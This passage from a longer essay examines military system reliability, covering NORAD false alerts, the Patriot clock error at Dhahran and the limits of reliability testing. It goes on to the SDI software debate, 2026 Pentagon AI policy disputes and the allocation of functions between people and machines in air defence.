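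Brown also assured Carter that the incident had stayed within the command and control community. But reports of the incident alarmed the Soviet leadership, which complained to Washington, according to the National Security Archive.

Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. NORAD then set up a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress. Tests no longer had to run on the computers used to watch for real missiles.

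### The chip of June 1980

The next false alerts came from the failed chip that turned NORAD's filler messages into reports of missiles. In 1985 GAO testimony, officials put the chip's price at 46 cents. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alerts and found, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), that the chip had replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The errors appeared in random parts of the message and reached random command posts.

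On 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. The screens cleared and later showed intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon then received its own warning of submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's staff could not see these warnings because they had no display of what their own computers were sending out.

The officers did not believe the attack was real because the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence of launches made no sense, and different command posts saw different attacks. If the chip had sent the same plausible attack to every post, only the sensor data would have shown that it was false. Even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, an airborne command post took off in the Pacific because the alert procedure was already under way.

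NORAD left the equipment in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error. It recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again.

This was a component failure, but a gap in the design let it cause an alert. The designers had left out the standard checks for corrupted data and a comparison of outgoing messages with the data behind them. NORAD later added both, gave its staff a display of outgoing messages and removed the missile count from the filler messages. Unlike the moon's echo, corrupted data were a familiar problem with well-known remedies, and Borning called the omission a grave oversight.

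Senators Hart and Goldwater nevertheless concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people had evaluated the false information correctly. On that view, the system includes its operators, and an error they catch in time is not a failure of the system. But the senators also asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had arrived just before it. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts had held 3,703 routine conferences on signals or changes to sensors that posed no threat, and 147 on possible threats. These conferences gave officers practice at dismissing signals, which helps only when the signals are false.

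After three incidents in May and June 1980, Brown was less reassuring than before and told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive.

### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounding 97 people. A battery of Patriots, the American air-defence missiles that shot down allied aircraft in 2003, was on duty but did not fire.

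GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. When the radar first detected an object that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next. The system then examined only a small area, called the range gate, around that point. It treated an object inside the gate as a Scud and could go on to track and intercept it.

To make the prediction, the computer needed the missile's speed and the time. Its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer converted into seconds. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form:

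0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011… in binary

The computer's registers, the small stores it used for arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, which grew for as long as the machine ran:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. GAO calculated the resulting shift in the range gate, and Israeli data showed the size of such a shift relative to the gate. The percentages for 48 and 100 hours in the table below are scaled from the Israeli figure in proportion to running time.

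| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The distances assume a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as roughly 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the radar's search area was in the wrong place. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, said that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

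The Patriot's designers built it for Europe, to shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. After four hours, the same clock error would have shifted the gate by about nine metres for a target at that top speed. In Saudi Arabia, however, the batteries stayed in fixed positions, ran for days and faced much faster targets.

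On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but did not use the data to calculate when the old version would stop working. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

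In the meantime, crews could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have reduced the system's availability by about 0.3 per cent. Judged by uptime alone, the battery's 100 hours of continuous running would have looked excellent. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders because they feared they would cause an unexpected shutdown. The Army learned of the problem because the Israelis did use them.

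Dhahran was therefore a case of use outside the stated conditions, made worse by a warning that did not say how long a run time was too long. Nothing stopped the harm there. In the three NORAD incidents, an alarm prompted officers to look for evidence against it, but a crew gets no such prompt when a system misses a missile.

### A wider word or a better specification?

There are good reasons to resist Borning's wider use of "reliability". Testers need something to test against, and Borning noted that a typical defence contract called for a test of every item in the specification. He also conceded that nobody can estimate how many errors remain in a program without a complete specification. A buyer can hardly reject a product for failing to meet an unwritten requirement, and it seems unfair to blame the supplier afterwards, when the missing requirement looks obvious.

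It is also unclear whose intention should count. Smith imagines a public that wants peace, a president who takes that to mean a strong defence, and a defence department that takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician writes a program to tell two volts from four. The program might do exactly what the technician intended without doing anything for peace. An investigator who asks what the makers should have intended must choose among these people. The same problem matters in deciding who was at fault when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

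On this view, the remedy is to write better specifications without changing the word's definition. In a later review of critical defence software, GAO found that ill-defined and changing requirements were a recurring problem, and that some developers had tested systems against inaccurate models. Even Smith thought attempting a proof was useful, because it forces people to spell out their model and often exposes mistakes.

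The June 1980 failure is the best case for this remedy, since a requirement for standard error checks would probably have prevented both alerts. In its 1981 report, GAO judged that failures like this one and the one in November 1979 were preventable. Thule is a harder case. The 1957 requirement included an attempt to list natural causes of false alarms, and more diligence might have added the moon, but no amount of it could have shown that the list was complete. GAO accepted in the same report that false indications of launches could happen again, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, a reply to Smith, likewise observed that some computer failures have causes so subtle that only experience revealed them.

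It makes sense to keep the narrow meaning of reliability for contracts and tests, which need a fixed standard. But a good result then shows only that the system met its specification, the first of the four standards. Whether the specification suits the present use is a separate question, which needs its own evidence and someone responsible for checking it as conditions change. The Patriot project office was well placed to do this because it knew that the gate shifted by 20 per cent in eight hours and that tracking failed at 50 per cent. It could have worked out the 20-hour limit and sent it to every crew two weeks before the attack.

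## How much evidence shows that a system is reliable enough, and who decides?

The usual way to find out whether a machine meets its specification is to run it many times, count the failures and compare the count with the limit. Stricter limits require more runs, and some are so strict that nobody could do enough. Someone then has to decide whether weaker evidence is acceptable. In the United States, the question of who should decide led to a public dispute in 2026.

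### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a machine fails with the same probability p each time it runs, and no run affects another. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, testers can ask how large p could be before such a run of luck became hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

If a launcher has worked in all 300 test launches, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails at most about once in 100 launches. This limit is 3 divided by the number of launches, where 3 is a rounded value of −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Dividing 3 by any target failure rate gives the number of trials without failure needed to show, with the same confidence, that a system meets the target.

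| Reliability to be shown | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Raising the required reliability by one nine, for example from 99 to 99.9 per cent, multiplies the number of trials needed by about ten. Failures during the test also raise the number. If the system fails once, showing 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence takes 473 trials.

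The test can also fail machines that are better than required. A machine that works 99.9 per cent of the time fails a tenth as often as a 99 per cent target allows, but it still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If testers then fix the fault, the earlier clean runs strictly do not count towards the repaired program, because it is a new program and the repair may have made it worse. In *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Adams (1990) cites estimates that removing a known error introduces another one between 5 and 50 per cent of the time.

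For false alarms, testers measure operating time instead of counting trials. After T years without a false alarm, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/T a year. A warning computer with no false alarms in its first year might therefore still average almost three a year, and it would take 30 years without one to show a rate below one per decade.

### Failure rates too low to test

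Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA engineers, calculated how long such testing would take for the strictest targets in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their example, a system may have no more than a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. That corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10 copies running at once they would wait about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies 114 years.

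Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by extrapolating. As programmers remove bugs, the remaining ones tend to appear less often, and a curve fitted to the early bugs may predict the failure rate after later ones are removed. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. In the other five programs, the last bug they would have to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

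Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 inputs, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in ten billion inputs. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can show independence at such low rates without the same impossible amount of testing. Experiments with programs written this way added to their doubts.

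Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in 1993 by asking what a clean record says about the future. If testers start with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and it then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. It would need about 10¹⁰ failure-free hours, or more than a million years, for its chance of failing in the next ten hours to be as low as 10⁻⁹. Testers who already have good reason to trust a program need less testing, but most of their confidence then comes from that reason and not from the tests. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

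Modest levels of reliability can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards have to cover every case, so they are unlikely to require measurement, and a supplier who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce a risk.

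Testing can show whether many command and control functions meet their reliability targets. Three thousand trials without an error would support a claim that an identification program gets 99.9 per cent of tracks right, and a computer might run them overnight. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system gets one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, testing to even the 10⁻⁹ target takes only 16 days. They didn't expect this to help much with real-time systems, which usually receive many inputs a second. They also noted that testers need time to check whether each answer is right.

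A missile attack, however, is a very rare input. On these figures alone, testers could simulate thousands of attacks and put a low upper limit on the chance that a warning system would miss one, but the simulated attacks might not resemble a real one.

### Trials that do not resemble the war

The failure rate from the 3/n formula applies only to the conditions of the trials. After eight hours, the search area of the Patriot battery at Dhahran had shifted by only 20 per cent, and the battery could still track. Testers could have run it for eight hours 299 times, seen no failure from this fault and claimed 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. The claim would have been correct for eight-hour runs, but it would not have applied once the battery had been on for 100 hours.

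Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each on a program that always gives the same response to the same input, they have 30 trials, not 300. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Test results also depend on the number of users. Adams describes an exercise with the World Wide Military Command and Control System, the American global network, in which messages moved at a satisfactory rate during routine operation, but performance fell drastically when additional regional centres joined. A test at routine load would have missed this problem, and all the centres are likely to join in a crisis.

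Random tests can overstate how reliable a system will be against an opponent who chooses its inputs. Suppose an identification program handles 999 of 1,000 possible approach paths correctly. Testers who pick paths at random will find it 99.9 per cent reliable, and more random trials would only confirm that figure. But an enemy who discovers the remaining path can send every aircraft along it, and the program will fail every time.

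Testers can play the enemy and look for a path through the program that leads to failure. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't produce a failure rate, because nobody knows whether a real enemy would search in the same places or with the same patience. If the testers find nothing after a month, the program may be sound, or they may not have thought of the right attack.

Testers of nuclear warning systems have no real attacks to learn from, and officers in a simulation usually know that nobody is about to die.

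### The dispute over "Star Wars"

Computer scientists argued about these limits most fully in the 1980s, over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Satellites with sensors, weapons and computers were to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. According to Adams, the command system would have to deal with thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys in about 30 minutes. A 1983 Pentagon study estimated that the system would need 10 million lines of code, and some later estimates exceeded 40 million.

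David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, resigned in 1985 from a computing panel for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned US missile defense system. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody could trust the system's software. Programmers would have to write it without knowing for certain how the enemy's warheads and decoys would behave. Parts of the computer network might be destroyed during the battle in ways nobody could predict. Testers could not stage a realistic attack beforehand, and there would be no time to correct mistakes during a real one.

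Large programs usually become dependable only after their users have found many of the bugs, but missile defence software would have to work the first time it was used. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to be confident that it would work, and that a defence nobody trusts would not allow either side to give up its missiles. He did not claim to have proved that the software would fail.

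John McCarthy's draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) accuses the critics of wishful thinking. McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought they had pointed out real difficulties and then jumped to the conclusion that nobody could overcome them. Some wrote as if the principles of computer science ruled the system out, but he argued that no such principle existed. He added that programming errors had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware faults had. Software also made up a fairly small part of the cost of most military programmes, so there was plenty of room to spend more on it if missile defence needed better software.

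McCarthy was right that no theorem showed the system to be impossible. His draft also proposes a sensible survey of past projects to find out what share of their failures, delays and extra costs came from software, and he admits that his answers are impressions from reading newspapers. But the space programme is a weak precedent. Its engineers could fly a spacecraft, study what went wrong and correct the software before the next flight, and nobody was trying to make the flight fail. Extra money also doesn't remove the limit that Butler and Finelli later calculated, because testing would take more than a century even with 10,000 copies of a system.

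A missile defence, however, doesn't need a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹. A government might welcome a system with a 90 per cent chance of working in an attack. Twenty-nine trials without a failure would be enough to show that, but each trial would have to be a full-scale nuclear attack.

The panel that Parnas had left, known as the Eastport Study Group and chaired by Danny Cohen, agreed that a single, tightly coordinated program would be too complex, but it blamed earlier planners for designing the weapons first and leaving the software until later. It proposed a loosely coupled design, in which groups of satellites would fight largely on their own and exchange little information. A failure in one group would then tend to stay there, and testers could test one group and infer how the whole system would perform. The design would cause some waste, for example when two groups shot at the same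 missile.

Parnas replied that the groups would need each other's data to track warheads, so they could not be as separate as the panel supposed. Each group would also need its own large and difficult program. Another problem is common faults, which Butler and Finelli found in redundant software. If every group runs the same program and one mistakes a decoy for a warhead, the others probably will too, even if they exchange few messages. The panel's design would therefore be much better at limiting the effects of a broken satellite than those of a mistaken assumption in the shared program.

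The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, reviewed the matter in 1988. Its report, *SDI*, gives more support to Parnas than to the panel. OTA judged that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war. It did not quantify that probability, and could hardly have done so without the missing tests.

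Part of the disagreement was about the aim. Adams notes that Parnas took Reagan's goal literally, while Cohen regarded any progress towards missile defence as a major accomplishment. A defence that stops 99 per cent of 10,000 warheads still lets 100 through, far too many to protect cities. But the first phase of the official plan was only meant to reduce Soviet planners' confidence in an attack. An unproven defence, though useless for Parnas's purpose, might do that because the planners could not test it either.

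The United States never deployed the system. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit. In May he said its success rate would be very close to 100 per cent. Computers are much faster than in 1985, so engineers can simulate far more attacks. They still cannot stage a real one, and a simulation depends on what its designers know about the enemy's decoys. If "very close to 100 per cent" means 99 per cent for each missile, testers would need 299 interceptions without a failure, under realistic conditions, to show it.

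### Building a case from evidence

If tests alone can't justify enough confidence, developers have to add other kinds of evidence. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council committee considered how. It found that developers of critical software reviewed, tested and documented their work more than commercial firms did, but used essentially the same methods. Those methods could not dependably deliver the complex systems of the day. Certification had a mixed record, and some schemes were counterproductive.

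The committee proposed that developers make an explicit dependability case. Developers would state exactly which properties the system must have and what they assume about its surroundings, including the people who operate it. They would then give evidence that the system has those properties, in a form outsiders can check. Testing would remain essential, but it would support particular claims alongside mathematical proof, design analysis and records from use.

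In one of the committee's examples, a computer system at an air traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, shut down on 14 September 2004. The backup failed within a minute of taking over, and controllers lost voice contact with aircraft over a large area. Aircraft came too close to each other at least five times, and only their onboard warning devices prevented collisions. The system had shut down because a timer in its software reached zero. The authorities knew about the bug and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days until a fix arrived, but the staff hadn't done so.

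A test lasting a few days would have found nothing wrong. A dependability case would have had to state that someone restarts the system every 30 days. A reviewer could have asked who was responsible for the restart, how anyone would know if it didn't happen, and why the backup should survive a fault that stopped the main system. The Patriot's designers similarly assumed, without stating it, that a battery would move after a few hours.

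A written case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found the document full of errors and concluded that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Its writers usually want the system to enter service, so the value of such a case depends heavily on a reader with the expertise to find its flaws and the authority to reject it.

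### The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons

For some American weapons, Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy first issued in 2012, sets out who decides whether the evidence of reliability is enough. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The Federation of American Scientists reported when the directive was issued that its purpose was to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The causes of failure it lists include coding errors, human error, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks. This is a fairly wide view of reliability, since it includes failures caused by an enemy.

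The current version of the directive, from January 2023, requires rigorous testing to show that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise failures, and testers must repeat some of this work when the software changes. The directive doesn't give a failure rate, a number of trials or a level of confidence. This is understandable in a rule that covers everything from small drones to ships, but it leaves reviewers to decide how much evidence is enough.

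Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) describes the working group that supports the reviewers as a new senior-level oversight body.

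Much of the equipment discussed so far never goes to these officials for review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and vehicles against sudden or very large attacks, which covers much of air defence. Decision-support systems also fall outside the senior review, because a person selects the target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Changing the definition also changes which weapons need the most senior approval.

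The public cannot easily tell how strict the reviewers are. When DefenseScoop asked about the reviews for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Secrecy about an enemy's possible targets is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from learning whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon for lack of evidence.

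### Faster fielding and fewer testers

In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that set a goal of giving the armed forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law, including rules on testing. Its rationale is that moving too slowly is riskier than accepting imperfect alignment, meaning that a model may not always behave as its makers intend.

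This argument deserves serious consideration because delay can also kill people, as it did when the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day late. If a new model makes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, each additional month of testing keeps people using the worse one.

Nobody knows whether a new model is better at a given military task until someone has checked. The National Research Council cites a count of 242 medical device recalls caused by faulty software between 1992 and 1998. In 192 of them, maintenance had introduced the defect. Replacing an AI model is a much larger change than a typical repair, so testers can't assume that the new model will do well on the questions its predecessor answered correctly.

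Thirty days might be enough for a useful test of a single, well-defined use. A model can answer 3,000 questions quickly, but if an officer needs 15 minutes to judge each answer, marking them takes 750 hours, or almost four weeks for five officers working full time. If all the answers were right and the questions resembled real work, this test would support a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability. A claim of 99 per cent would need about 75 hours of marking. Each additional use of the model, and each new model, needs its own set of questions.

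On 5 June 2026 the White House added to the pressure with NSPM-11, which also contains the newest American definition of reliability. The memorandum requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly, and to submit standard methods for testing AI. The faster procedures could therefore be ready before anyone had approved the test methods. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money.

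A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to Hegseth, warning that a rapid update could endanger American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the use of human judgment. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

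Meanwhile, the Pentagon has weakened the office best placed to check the results, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. After a memorandum from Hegseth in May 2025, the office lost many of its civilian staff, including some who assess individual weapons. GAO, the congressional auditor that investigated the Patriot failure, found that continued staff shortages would make it hard for the office to oversee testing effectively (GAO, 2026).

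The office was already stretched. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to oversee more of the programmes that use a fast-track route to field new weapons. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). These programmes skip some of the usual steps, so an independent check could matter most for them.

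The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a different course in its draft of the annual defense bill, finished on 10 June. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. It would also set criteria for testing and make the test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

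Under the draft, the Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which is a promising way to improve the evidence. Near misses are much more common than disasters, and a record of them can reveal a weakness before anyone dies. The Israeli data on the Patriot were evidence of this kind, but the Army did not work out in time what they meant. A central record would help only if someone had the time and duty to analyse it.

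The committee's draft would ban the use of AI and autonomy to decide on launching or detonating a nuclear weapon, regardless of how much evidence shows that the system is reliable. The draft does not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Another measure, in a collection of AI legislation kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver under Directive 3000.09, including the reason and expected duration. Congress could then count how often the Pentagon waives the review.

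Even good rules may not be enough. In October, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described another GAO report, which found that Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely. The surveyed projects included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

### Developer or user as judge

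The companies that make the newest models know a great deal about the models' weaknesses and may have their own views on where the models are safe to use. Arms Control Today reports that on 9 January Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an American AI company with Pentagon contracts, refused to remove terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The dispute over weapons was largely about who judges whether a model is reliable enough.

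Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions.

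Going by their statements, the two sides mostly agreed on what the models should do at the time, but disagreed about who could change that later and on what evidence. Neither statement gave a failure rate or described a test that would settle the question.

The developer has seen how its model behaves across a wide range of tasks and knows faults that a buyer might take months to discover. It usually knows much less about the military setting, such as the sensors, the enemy and the crew's rules, and some of this is secret. A contractual ban is also imprecise, because it applies to a whole category of weapons however well a particular one performs in tests. A company that can forbid a use can interfere with operations for reasons unrelated to reliability.

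The Pentagon knows the setting and answers to elected officials for the result. However, a lawful use is not necessarily a reliable one, and permission for every lawful use does not set how often a model may fail. The Pentagon's judgment is more trustworthy if it has good testers who can delay a system, but in 2026 it was promising models within 30 days while its independent test office shrank. Neither party is a disinterested judge. Certification by NATO or national bodies, which is a NATO principle, would come closer to disinterested judgment if the certifying body did not report to the people who want to field the system.

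Under NSPM-11, the government decides whether a system is reliable enough. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can keep such a company on for up to a year if necessary, for reasons that include arrangements for testing and evaluation. Nguyen and Horowitz link this rule to the dispute with Anthropic in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. They also note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not an outside regulator, accountable for the use of AI.

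## Which functions should be left to the machine?

A machine that has passed its tests may still be the wrong choice for part of a job. Function allocation is the division of tasks, and of the authority to carry them out, between people and machines. In air defence, each of the seven functions, from detecting a target to assessing the shot, has to be divided this way. A division that works against a bomber half an hour away may be useless against a missile 15 seconds away.

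### Fitts's list

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues made the first formal attempt at a method for deciding which functions to give to machines. Their report on air navigation and traffic control listed what people and the machines of the day each did better.

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Applying great force smoothly and precisely |
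| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant facts | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a rule | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Exercising judgment | Doing many different things at once |

Designers drew a simple rule from the list: give people and machines the tasks each does best. In SAGE, computers handled tracking and steering while officers handled identification, which fits the rule closely.

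The rule worked while machines were simple. Computers now recognise patterns and recall stored facts, so several entries have moved or are in dispute, and designers have to redo any division based on relative strengths whenever machines improve. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, describes the debate that followed. In 1963 a researcher named Jordan argued that comparing people with machines was a mistake, because the two complement each other and should share functions. The idea had little immediate effect. By 1970 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis was recommending roughly the opposite, that machines should do whatever they can. Making a machine more reliable often costs less than making a person more reliable, and many systems perform better with most of the work automated.

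Chapanis's approach leaves people with whatever was too difficult or expensive to automate, and those tasks may not form a job that anyone can do. Designers usually look for overload, but Hawley and colleagues consider too little work even more troublesome. Even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since they can write entries without thinking about them. The leftover tasks may also make no sense together. For example, an officer who handles only the tracks that the computer can't handle rarely sees how ordinary traffic behaves, so has little to compare the odd ones with.

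Designers also have less freedom than the methods assume. Managers often decide beforehand to automate certain functions, and some requirements leave no choice. For example, Hawley and colleagues call it totally unacceptable for a computer to launch nuclear missiles without human consent. Formal methods are most useful for the functions that remain after such decisions.

### Ten levels of automation

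Fitts's list suggests that a function belongs either to a person or to a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers studying undersea robots, published a scale with eight steps between those extremes. Hawley and colleagues adapt this version of the scale from Sheridan's later work:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
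| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts by itself and ignores the person |

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it changes the kind of error that follows when the operator does nothing. Engineers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. If the operator is busy with another track or the screen has gone blank, a level 5 system does not fire and an attacker may get through, whereas a level 6 system fires, perhaps at a friendly aircraft.

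A single level on the automation scale can't describe a whole air-defence system, because the same system may track aircraft without human help and still need approval to fire. The scale also measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options a person receives, while levels 7 to 9 concern what information the person receives after the system acts. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

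### A separate level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed setting the level of automation separately for four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage, then examines its likely effects on the people involved, starting with four main ones.

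- Mental workload may become too high or too low.
- Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next, may suffer.
- Complacency may set in, so that people stop checking.
- Skills may fade because people no longer use them.

The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. If a level of automation does badly on any of these criteria, the designer tries another level. Parasuraman and colleagues were willing to keep people actively involved even where full automation would, in theory, perform better.

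The table below applies the model to the seven air-defence functions, first for a raid by aircraft still minutes away, then for the 15-second missile engagement in Shin and Ramanathan's example. The levels are illustrative.

| Function | Stage | Aircraft, minutes away | Missile, seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Acquire | 7 | 7 |
| Track | Analyse | 7 | 7 |
| Identify | Analyse | 4 | 7 |
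| Judge the threat | Analyse | 4 | 7 |
| Assign a weapon | Choose | 4 | 7 |
| Fire | Act | 5 | 6 |
| Assess | Acquire and analyse | 4 | 7 |

Detection and tracking suit a high level of automation in both cases. They involve far more measurements than people could process, and the next radar sweep often corrects a small error. Officers still need to be able to open a track and see the reports behind it, in case the computer has merged two aircraft into one.

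Identification is different because later functions act on a wrong label instead of correcting it. Given several minutes, an officer can radio the aircraft, telephone a neighbouring centre or send a fighter to look, and may learn something that the computer has no access to. If the computer only suggests a label and shows the evidence for it, the officer can still make these checks. An incoming missile leaves no time for them, so the computer has to apply the label itself.

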